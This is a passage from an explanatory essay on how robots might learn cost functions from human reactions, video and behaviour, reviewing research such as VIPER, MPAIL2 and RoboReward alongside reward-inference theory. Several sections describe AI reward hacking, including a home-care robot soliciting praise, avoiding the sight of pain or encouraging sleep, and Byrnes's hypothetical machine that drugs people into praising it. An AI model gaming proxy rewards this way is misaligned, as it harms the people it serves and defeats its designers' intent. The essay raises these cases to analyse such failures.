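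In both studies, the researchers used predicted reactions to make a car drive better, and they measured the driving. They didn't check whether the car's behaviour made anyone calmer or happier. Testing a social cost would require people to live with the robot and report how they feel.

### Reading the faces of people who watch a robot

The robot could also judge how it is doing from the resident's face. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to work out from people's faces whether something good or bad had just happened. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the score, so they had a reason to care about it. The researchers wanted natural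 expressions, not deliberate signals to the taxi, so they said only that they were recording reactions for research.

The researchers first tried to rank the three kinds of event from best to worst themselves, by watching the faces alongside a disguised version of the game. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. The network received facial movements and head motion from a short period around each event, including some time afterwards because people react late. It ranked the events significantly better than chance on recordings held back from training.

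They then tested it live with ten new viewers. As each person watched, the taxi updated its estimate of which events were good and changed its driving to match. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi that moved at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. The network also worked to some extent on a different task, where a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. When the researchers averaged the scores from all the viewers, its ranking of eight recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

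A planner cannot use this method directly, because it has to compare plans before the resident reacts to any of them. Its world model would first have to predict her expression under each plan, and the network could then score the predicted face. Errors in either step would affect the cost. The viewers in the experiment were also giving the taxi their full attention, whereas a resident might be smiling at the television while the robot breaks a plate. The network would score the robot's action favorably, because it receives no information about what the robot or anyone else is doing.

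### Brain signals

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use brain activity instead of faces or pulses. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people produce these responses involuntarily, so a robot can get feedback without interrupting its work. It criticises earlier systems for reducing the response to a yes or no, which discards information about how certain the reading is.

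*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added such readings to the reward of a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The arm learned faster than one trained on a sparse reward alone. With some weightings of the brain signal it also succeeded more often, so the engineers again had to balance the human signal against the task.

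Like facial reactions, error-related potentials come too late for a planner that is still comparing options. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) returns to the approach of *Visceral Machines*. It predicts the brain's response from an image and uses the prediction in a reward model for driving. Such a model could score an imagined scene without anyone wearing electrodes. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training a reward model to predict both brain signals and explicit ratings, in the hope that it will be more robust than a model trained on ratings alone. Signs of negative emotion could add a further penalty. The benefits of this proposal are untested.

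General-purpose models may already contain some of the information needed for a cost function. *Reason to Play* (2026) used the internal states of large reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, to predict the brain activity of people learning to play games. These predictions were about ten times as accurate as those from reinforcement learning agents, although the correlations were still low. Predictions from an untrained model's internal states were much worse, so most of the useful information came from training. Larger models weren't consistently better. The method resembles the small classifier suggested under Byrnes's essay, with brain activity in place of labels, but people would still have to decide which patterns of activity count as good.

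### Using likelihood as a reward

A video predictor can also supply a reward without any model of feelings. If it learns only from videos of experts, it will find expert behaviour likely and most other behaviour unlikely, so the agent can use the likelihood itself as its reward. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call this method VIPER. The reward at each step is

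rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, xₜ₊₁ is the next frame, and p is the probability that the video model gives to that frame. A planner could use −rₜ as its cost. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose whole video the model finds most likely.

Suppose the home-care robot's model has learned from videos of experienced carers, and the robot is comparing three two-step plans. The probabilities are invented, and for real frames they would be far smaller.

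| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand the resident a chopping board, then wait beside her | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61 |
| B: walk to the stove, then take the spoon from her hand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.11 + 3.00 = 3.10 |
| C: stand still | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |

Plan A beats plan B because carers rarely take the spoon out of someone's hand, and that one unlikely step in B outweighs its ordinary beginning. But plan C beats both. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same whatever the carer is doing, so a video in which nothing changes is very likely at every step.

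Escontrela and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated robot arm. The model gave high likelihoods to videos in which the arm didn't move, and agents trained on that reward rarely touched anything. Using only every fourth frame helped, because an expert's arm moves noticeably between those frames. The researchers also point out that the most likely sequence may be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that is extremely unlikely to happen. They therefore added a reward for exploration to keep the agent's behaviour as varied as the experts', and found that the behaviour collapsed without it.

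With these corrections, the method worked on 28 tasks involving simulated bodies, Atari games and a robot arm. On the simulated bodies, agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot arm they performed better than those agents, because the true reward came only at the end of a task while the video model gave feedback at every step. One agent learned a saucepan task on an arm, although the video model's training data included no demonstration of that task on that arm. The data did include other tasks on the same arm and many tasks on a different one.

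The "experts" were computer programs, though. For the bodies and games, the researchers trained agents on the true reward and kept videos of the agents' best attempts. For the arm, they used a motion planner with full information about the scene. These results show that a video model can recover behaviour that a program has already mastered. Learning from videos of human carers would be harder, since carers differ in style, make mistakes and have bodies unlike the robot's.

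A test on the game Pong shows how the model can pick up the wrong details. The experts in the videos never lost a point, so the opponent's score was always zero. Once an opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard looked unlike anything in the videos and the agent played erratically. Its play became more stable when the researchers covered the scoreboard during the video model's training. An agent in a home could have the same problem with anything the carers' videos happened to have in common.

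Escontrela and colleagues also warn that an agent may prefer situations that the model can predict confidently. A sleeping resident is much easier to predict than one who is cooking, so the robot could lower its cost by encouraging the resident to sleep. Video models have improved since 2023 and might generalise better, but even a perfect one would measure how typical the robot's behaviour is of carers. The resident's feelings would affect the cost only indirectly, through the choice of carers whose videos were used for training.

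### Using distance to a goal

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, short for value-implicit pre-training, learned a reward from videos of people going about ordinary activities. They treat the last frame of any stretch of video as the goal that the person was working towards. From the order of the frames, a network learns to produce embeddings in which the distance between a frame and the goal reflects roughly how many steps remain. This needs no labels and no record of the person's movements. To use the network, an engineer gives the robot a picture of the desired result, g. The reward for moving from image oₜ to image oₜ₊₁ is the reduction in distance,

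R = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

where φ turns an image into an embedding. If the distance falls from 5 to 4 and then to 2, the rewards are 1 and 2. The total of 3 is just the starting distance minus the final one, so what happens in between makes no difference to it.

Ma and colleagues trained the network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos, and tested it with a planner that controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. For tasks such as opening a cupboard, the planner simulated action sequences and scored them by the reward. It succeeded about 30% of the time with 32 sequences in each round of planning, and 44% of the time with more sequences. When the researchers measured distance with other well-known image networks instead, more search often made the results worse, because the planner found sequences that reduced the distance without making progress on the task.

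They also trained a real robot arm on about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The arm folded a towel in nine out of ten attempts when training gave more weight to moments with high reward, compared with two out of ten when every moment had equal weight. It also did better with the reward weighting at closing a drawer, pushing a bottle and placing a toy melon.

DINO-WM also uses this kind of distance. VIP makes it more useful by learning from human video what progress towards a goal looks like, but the user still has to choose the goal.

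### Why prediction alone gives no motive

All of these methods add a component that turns the predictor's output into a reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) explains why an agent needs this component. He was responding to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mostly from their own experience.

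Byrnes imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue. She can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who stand in the queue get some, and that nobody minds. These facts give her no reason to join the queue unless she already wants ice cream. Byrnes thinks the same is true of knowledge about feelings. A hunter predicts what an animal wants so that he can kill it. Sociopaths can pass the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone understands that another person has a false belief, and they can use that understanding to manipulate people. An agent might therefore predict human suffering perfectly and be indifferent to it.

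He thinks two kinds of experience make this hard to accept. The first is social. Most people have social drives, so when they see someone they admire do something, they often start to want to do it too, and they mistake this for a natural consequence of understanding other people. The second is experience with language models, whose initial training turns predictions directly into behaviour. A model that has learned to predict a kind reply in some context will produce one there. In a planning agent, predictions of what someone else will do are separate from the commands that move the agent's own arms, and they don't become commands unless the designer builds in a way to convert them.

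By this argument, even a very good world model wouldn't be enough to make an agent kind. The argument doesn't refute McCluskey's proposal, because he would put the prediction into the cost module. Suppose the world model predicts that the resident's mood will be 7 out of 10 under plan A and 4 under plan B. Let the cost be −w times her mood, plus other terms that are equal for both plans. With the same predictions, the robot chooses plan A if w is 1 and plan B, which leaves her in a worse mood, if w is −1, so its motive comes entirely from the weight.

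An experiment with VIPER shows a similar reversal. Escontrela and colleagues tested a version of their reward based on an existing exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching situations its model predicts badly. They reversed the sign, so that the agent lost reward for prediction errors and had a reason to stay close to the experts' behaviour. The agents then avoided surprises, and many settled into a fixed pose.

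Byrnes accepts that a suitable reward could give an agent social motives. He thinks human brains have one, and much of his research is on how it produces drives such as sympathy. He objects to putting a predictor in the cost because the agent would then pursue whatever the predictor measures. If the predictor responds to smiles, the agent is motivated to produce smiles, and a person's happiness matters to it only to the extent that happiness and smiling occur together.

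The choice of what to predict would matter even if the predictor made no mistakes. The resident may want to walk to the shop although she knows that the walk will tire her and make her knee hurt. A robot that minimises her predicted discomfort would try to keep her at home, whereas one that gives weight to what she wants would fetch her coat. Her face and pulse during the walk may mostly show discomfort. Her habit of setting out every morning is better evidence of what she wants, but a robot can use it only if it can infer goals from actions.

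## How is a cost inferred from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. If the resident's cost consisted only of tiredness and knee pain, she would stay at home. But she walks to the shop every morning, so the algorithm has to assign the shop enough value to outweigh them.

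A robot could also copy what people do without modelling why they do it, which is called behaviour cloning. This is simpler because a network only has to predict the action a person took in each situation, but the copied behaviour may be useless once the situation changes. If somebody moves the kitchen table, a robot that has copied a carer's movements may walk into it, whereas a robot with a cost that favours reaching the stove can plan a route around it.

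### Fitting a cost to behaviour

People don't always take their best option, so the algorithm needs a rule that connects costs to behaviour and allows for mistakes. The usual choice is the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008:

P(τ) = e^(−C(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions), C(τ) is its total cost, and Z is the sum of e^(−C) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the resident can walk to the shop at a cost of 1, walk to the gate and back at a cost of 2, or stay in at a cost of 3. The model predicts that she walks to the shop on 67% of mornings, walks to the gate and back on 24%, and stays in on 9%.

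With only two options, the maximum-entropy formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers use for paired comparisons. In effect, the algorithm treats each thing a person does as a comparison in which she preferred it to her other options. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions with the same average cost, the formula gives the most spread-out one, so it adds the fewest assumptions about how people choose.

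The algorithm looks for the cost function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose the cost function has one adjustable weight, w, which it adds for each minute the resident spends alone. In the recordings, experienced carers leave her alone for an average of 10 minutes per afternoon. With the current w, the robot's plans leave her alone for an average of 40. The slope of the log-probability with respect to w is the planner's average minus the carers', 40 − 10 = 30, so the algorithm raises w. The new plans leave her alone for less time. If their average drops to 5 minutes, the slope becomes −5 and the algorithm lowers w. Fitting stops when the two averages match.

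The same loop works for a neural network, which has millions of weights instead of one. The planner acts under the current cost, and training then lowers the cost of what people did and raises the cost of what the planner did. Training has to do both, because if it only lowered costs, it could give everything a low cost, which is the collapse that LeCun feared.

### When the actions are unknown

A video of a carer shows where her hands went but not the commands her brain sent to her muscles, and a robot with different arms couldn't use those commands anyway. Algorithms that learn from observation alone therefore define the cost over pairs of successive states, c(s, s′), and leave out the action. The robot's planner then has to find actions that produce similar changes.

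Many of these algorithms are adversarial. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the robot's. If the discriminator gives a transition a probability p of coming from the demonstrator, the reward for that transition can be ln(p / (1 − p)). This is about 2.2 when p is 0.9, 0 when p is 0.5, and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. As the robot improves, the discriminator must rely on subtler differences, so the reward keeps changing during training.

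Researchers normally learned a reward with a reinforcement learning policy in the training loop, and only afterwards gave the reward to a planner. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) puts the planner itself in the loop. Its method, MPAIL, has no trained policy. At each moment the planner samples many action sequences, predicts their results and combines the sequences, giving lower-cost ones exponentially more weight. The robot acts, the discriminator trains on the new transitions, and a value network (the counterpart of LeCun's critic) learns to estimate rewards beyond the planning horizon.

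The researchers first tested MPAIL on a simulated car that had to reach a point about 14 metres away, using four demonstrations from a trained program. During training, the car always started within a metre of the same spot. They then tested it from starting points anywhere in a square 40 metres wide. MPAIL reached the goal from far more of them than GAIL, a standard adversarial method that trains a policy and discards the reward afterwards. The planner could plan at most three metres ahead, so the learned reward and value must have guided it well outside the demonstrations. MPAIL kept much of its advantage when it also had to learn its world model.

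The second test used a small real car and a recording of a single drive, which contained only positions and velocities. Velocity was measured relative to the car's body, so it took two successive states to tell which direction the car was going around the track. After training in simulation, MPAIL followed the recorded path with an average error of 0.17 metres over its best five laps. The error was 0.37 metres for the two-stage method, after some hand-tuning, and 0.56 for GAIL. MPAIL drove at 0.7 metres per second, closer to the demonstrator's 1.0 than either of the others. The two-stage method used the same learned reward as GAIL, so its smaller error suggests that GAIL's reward was better than its policy.

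### Learning all the parts together

MPAIL's successor learns everything from scratch on a real robot arm. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, describe MPAIL2, which trains five networks at once:

- The encoder, which takes in camera images and joint readings, and the dynamics network, which is the world model, train jointly on prediction error alone.
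- The reward network learns to score the demonstrations' transitions above the robot's own past transitions. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply between them.
- The value network again serves as the critic.
- The policy suggests whole action sequences to the planner. It supplies about 5% of the 512 sequences that the planner samples in each round, and the rest are random variations on the current plan.

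This is close to LeCun's design, except that a learned reward replaces his intrinsic cost. One experiment supports his separation of the world model from the preferences. When Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on errors in the reward and value, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point in four of five training runs. The reward network could then no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

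People demonstrated by steering the arm with a keyboard or a 3D mouse. MPAIL2 received the resulting observations but not the commands. The researchers compared it with a version without its planner, a behaviour-cloning method that did receive the commands, and a reinforcement learning method that received both the commands and a reward. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Without planner, best | Behaviour cloning, best | Reinforcement learning |
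|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 10 | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick up a block and place it | 10 | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 15 | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Push a block, demonstrations from one camera only | 10 | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

The robot learned to pick up and place a block in less than 40 minutes, including the time for putting the block back. It also learned to try again after a missed grasp, whereas the robot trained by behaviour cloning tended to continue the demonstrated movement with an empty gripper. Training carried over to related tasks. After learning to place the block on one side, the robot reached 94% on the opposite side, compared with 53% when it trained from scratch.

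The results for the best versions are better than a user would get, because the researchers saved a version every ten episodes and picked the most successful one afterwards. The final version of the block-pushing robot did worse than behaviour cloning. The reinforcement learning method's scores of zero came after very little training, and it did much better in simulation when it received the block's position instead of images. Even the video demonstrations showed the same robot arm, so the results don't establish that a robot can learn by watching a human.

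Planning helped most while the reward was changing. In simulated block pushing, the planner succeeded 70% of the time after 200 rounds of training, compared with 36% for the policy alone. After 500 rounds, the planner's success rate had fallen to 34% and the policy's had risen to 63%. The reward still agreed with the true score about as well as before, so Han and colleagues attribute the planner's decline to its search. Predictions also became much less reliable further ahead. On the real robot, the error in predicted reward grew from 7% of the reward's normal variation at one step to 43% at seven steps, the full planning horizon.

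It is hard to tell from a robot like this whether the reward network has learned what the demonstrators were trying to do. On the real robot, the average reward of an attempt correlated strongly with how close the block ended up to the goal. But untrained networks gave correlations of similar size, because nearly any function of the camera image changes when the block moves. Training did correct the sign of the correlation, which was wrong for some untrained networks.

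### Different costs, same behaviour

A robot can learn to do a task without recovering the demonstrator's cost function, because many cost functions lead to the same behaviour. Some differ only in scale, which doesn't affect the choice of plan unless the robot adds other costs to the learned one.

Another kind of difference is harder to notice. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the cost of each step to

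c′(s, s′) = c(s, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As an example of potential-based shaping, suppose a resident can get from her bedroom to the kitchen through the hall or the living room. The bedroom and kitchen have potential 0, the hall has potential 5, and the living room has potential −1.

| Step | Original cost | Change | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom to hall | 1 | +5 | 6 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −5 | −4 |
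| **Total through the hall** | **2** | **0** | **2** |
| Bedroom to living room | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Living room to kitchen | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| **Total through the living room** | **4** | **0** | **4** |

Whatever a step adds on entering a room, the next step takes away on leaving it, so only the first and last potentials affect the total. The maximum-entropy model predicts that she goes through the hall 88% of the time under either cost. No record of her trips to the kitchen could show which cost is hers. (When later costs count for less by a factor γ at each step, the change becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the same cancellation occurs.)

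An engineer who read the new costs might wrongly conclude that the resident dreads the hall and is relieved to leave it. A planner that looked only one step ahead would wrongly choose the living room, which now costs 1, over the hall, which costs 6. A critic trained on the new costs would correct the planner's mistake by estimating the cost of the rest of the trip as −4 from the hall and 3 from the living room, which brings the totals back to 2 for the hall and 4 for the living room.

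Shaping changes a cost function without changing how it ranks complete trips. Other cost functions can fit everything a person has done equally well but rank options differently in situations she has never been in. If no carer in the recordings ever had to choose whether to attend first to a burning pan or a frightened resident, the recordings provide little evidence about which should come first.

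### The person who always takes the left door

In these examples we know, at least roughly, how the person chooses, and only her cost function is uncertain. If we also don't know how she chooses, the ambiguity gets much worse. Suppose the resident always goes out through the left door, which leads to the garden, and never through the right door, which leads to the street. Several combinations of goal and decision rule explain this equally well.

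| Her goal | Her decision rule | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be in the garden | She picks the door that serves her goal best | Open the left door |
| To be in the street | She picks the door that serves her goal worst | Take her to the right door |
| None | She goes left whatever she wants | Open either door |
| To be in the street | She picks the best door but believes the right one is locked | Tell her that it isn't |

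All four pairs predict that she will go left tomorrow, so watching her for another year would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that for any behaviour and any goal, some decision rule turns the goal into the behaviour. The proof takes one line, since the rule can ignore the goal and always produce the behaviour. The result holds even if the observer can already predict every action perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

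The second row seems absurd, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of goal and rule that fits the behaviour also generates it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three poor explanations come close to that minimum:

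- The person has no goal, and her rule is simply to behave as she does.
- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, including every slip and every forgotten tablet, and she achieves it perfectly.
- Her goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In a well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. Reversing both the goal and the rule that turns it into actions, so that the person seeks what the goal rates as bad, gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.

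The argument has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They also conjecture that realistic explanations are complex, and support this with examples. But the opposite pair alone is a serious problem, because a robot that adopted it would work against the person it was meant to help.

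People nonetheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. An algorithm's designers have to give it similar assumptions. The maximum-entropy model assumes that people choose lower-cost options more often, which rules out the resident who always picks the worst door. It also treats every departure from the best option as random.

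### When the model of human choice is wrong

Many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose the resident's exercises take 6 units of effort and bring 10 units of benefit the next day. Like many people, she discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything one day away by 2 and anything two days away by 3. On Monday, Tuesday's exercises look worthwhile, with an effort of 3 and a benefit of about 3.3. On Tuesday, the effort is 6 and the benefit is only 5, so she puts them off. An algorithm that assumed she weighed both days equally would wrongly conclude that she valued the benefit at less than 6.

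Joar Skalse, who studied reward learning at Oxford, argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that every model of human choice will contain errors. Researchers can keep improving the model if small errors in it lead to only small errors in the inferred cost. But if a slightly wrong model can give a completely wrong cost, he thinks they should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning. That would be a considerable loss, because people will always produce far more behaviour than ratings.

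In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one negative and one positive result. The negative result is that, when actions vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost identically to the model of human behaviour but whose true reward is about as far as possible from the inferred one.

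In one hypothetical example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and an unknown number, θ, determines which points she likes. The algorithm observes a single choice. She behaves exactly as the algorithm's model predicts, except that if θ is close to zero, she is vastly more likely than predicted to pick a point within a tiny interval. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes her overall behaviour. But the observed choice falls inside it, so under the correct model, that choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is close to zero. The algorithm's model leaves out this exception, so the algorithm may infer a very different value of θ.

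Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions somebody recorded. The second result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not bring vanilla back. Under this assumption,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of behaviour

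where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. The error in behaviour is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error in θ. The assumption isn't always true, and the researchers give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

The researchers also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Ten people played, and many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A model that assumed near-perfect flying therefore inferred the wrong position. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

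This is encouraging, but the unknown was a single number, whereas a cost for a household might have millions of weights. The researchers also assumed that enough data would determine the reward uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguities of the previous section. Distance between parameters can also be a misleading measure of error. Skalse points out that two rewards can be far apart as functions and still rank every way of behaving identically, as shaping shows. They can also be very close and rank everything in opposite order. If the true reward for the garden over the street is +0.01 and the inferred one is −0.01, the robot opens the wrong door despite an error of only 0.02.

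Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they analysed the common models of choice, including perfect rationality and the maximum-entropy model, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The limit that Hong and colleagues proved still holds under their smoothness assumption, but engineers would need evidence that the assumption holds for the people they are recording, and nobody has shown how to get that evidence for behaviour as varied as a carer's.

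### Changing the doors, modelling the mistakes

More varied data can rule out some explanations of a person's behavior. If a builder swaps the doors so that the right one now leads to the garden, and the resident starts going right, then she doesn't simply go left regardless of what she wants. An observer who watched someone choose perfectly in every possible environment could work out her reward up to harmless changes such as scaling. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is no longer guaranteed when the person makes mistakes. A resident who wants the street but always picks the worst door would also switch to the right-hand door after the swap, so the observer still couldn't distinguish her from someone who wants the garden.

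Researchers can also build particular mistakes into the model of how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, distinguishes between adding such details by hand and learning them from data. Hong and colleagues review examples of both. Some algorithms infer a person's reward together with her false beliefs about how a machine responds, or with her attitude to risk. One group tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and found it difficult without knowing something about the biases beforehand, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

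Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan that an algorithm can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, provided the kind of irrationality is known. For example, a perfectly patient resident would walk to the shop whether the trip was worth slightly more than the effort or ten times more. A short-sighted one would go only if it was worth a lot more, so the algorithm learns more about how much she values the trip when she goes.

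The robot can also keep a probability for each candidate cost function, rather than commit to one, and prefer plans that do reasonably well under all the likely ones. Dragan, who has worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recommends this in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. One of her examples is a robot that never meets lava during training, so it has no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The single best-fitting cost function may happen to treat lava as harmless. A robot that keeps a range of cost functions can detect its uncertainty and go round the lava. The same caution would help with something like persuasion, which is good in small amounts, when the data contain no examples of large amounts.

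Dragan adds that uncertainty doesn't protect against systematic mistakes in human feedback. Suppose the algorithm starts out treating it as equally likely that the resident values her exercises and that she doesn't. It assumes she would do them on 80% of mornings if she values them and on 20% if she doesn't. She does value them, but she procrastinates and does them on 3 mornings out of 10. The algorithm now puts the odds at 256 to 1 that she doesn't value them. After 20 mornings at the same rate, the odds are more than 65,000 to 1, so further data only makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer.

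Engineers could add a third possibility, that she values the exercises but puts them off, and does them on 30% of mornings. Ten mornings of data would favor this over "doesn't care" by only 1.3 to 1, and a hundred mornings by about 17 to 1. But if a resident who didn't care would also exercise on 30% of mornings, perhaps because her daughter nags her, no number of mornings could distinguish the two explanations. If the resident said she wished she exercised more, the engineers would have to decide how far to believe her, since people sometimes say such things to please their families.

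## What do learned costs capture about human welfare, and what do they miss?

A learned cost best captures things that most people can see and agree on, whether it comes from ratings, predictions or behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues' networks could usually predict which of two ordinary clips people would find more pleasant, at least when nearly everyone agreed. A similar network could probably distinguish a resident laughing at the stove from one lying on the floor.

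Learned scores can also measure whether a robot has done what somebody asked. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, which take in images and text, to rate a robot's progress on an instruction from 1 to 5 based on a video. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could become a failed attempt to clean the pot. On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the larger model's ratings were off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of the 22 models compared.

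The researchers then used the larger model's ratings to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

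RoboReward, a learned reward, produced most of the improvement that a person's judgements did. It rates a whole attempt at once, but a planner has to score each predicted state. On a simulated microwave-opening task, *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) found RoboReward more useful than a reward given only on success, but less useful than rewards given at every step.

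These results concern tasks someone has already chosen. RoboReward would give the same score of 5 for opening a drawer whether the resident wanted a spoon from it or had asked the robot to leave her letters inside alone.

### When the signs come apart from the welfare

Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on drips of morphine and heroin. They become so delirious that they praise and thank it for leaving the drip on. On the five questions behind his Prosociality Score Model, this scene could get 10 out of 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. With equal weights, those answers give a score of 8.0, compared with 4.8 for the robot helping the resident cook. Giving pain two or ten times the weight wouldn't help, because every answer is already as favourable as it can be.

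The network may have made no mistake. In the training videos, people mostly smile and say thank you when things are going well for them, but the machine produces smiles and thanks in a way the videos never showed.

Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, but he doesn't predict this particular outcome. The scene is so unlike the training videos that the network might score it quite differently, and an agent might not pursue it even if the score were high, much as he doesn't seek out heroin.

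A home-care robot could do something similar on a small scale. It could collect more praise by asking the resident every ten minutes whether she liked her dinner. It could also improve its score by leaving the room whenever her hip hurt, because the score depends on what the camera shows. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that people do this too, when they avoid hearing about harm they have caused.

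Another commenter objected that the drugged people are worse off only according to some theories of welfare. A hedonist, who measures welfare by pleasure and pain, might have to conclude that they are better off. Someone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences might have to conclude the same, if the drugged people now want the drip more than they wanted their old lives. The commenter listed several ways to avoid this conclusion. One could give less weight to future preferences, or to preferences for certain things, such as heroin. One could also count goods other than pleasure and satisfied preferences, or forbid acting on people without their consent.

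Byrnes replied that hedonists would regret switching the machine on too. The drugged people are one of many odd cases that the network might score too highly, and the machine could just as easily produce one that gives nobody any pleasure. That answers the objection on safety, but the engineers still need a theory of welfare. The five questions already imply part of one. Those about joy and pain cover things that would matter to a hedonist, while those about interaction, company and praise measure contact with the robot, which hardly anyone considers good in itself.

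The same commenter suggested that a better target would be how people today would judge the outcome if they were properly informed and not coerced or manipulated. They would also judge what happened along the way, including any killing or violation of consent. This handles the case of the drugged people, because almost anyone who learned about the beds and straps beforehand would reject the plan. The machine can't improve its score by changing people's minds afterwards, because only their judgement before it acts counts.

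Byrnes agreed that LeCun's phrase about perceiving joy was easy to improve on, but he knew of no cost function that gave strong reason to expect a safe agent. The commenter also noted that the suggestion might lock in today's moral views, and that even an AI that understood the target perfectly might be hard to train to pursue it. Another problem is that cameras can't record an informed judgement. Engineers could approximate one by showing raters a plan's predicted results before the robot acts, as ReQueST did with imagined clips, but raters who saw only the smiling faces would still approve the plan.

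### What raters don't see

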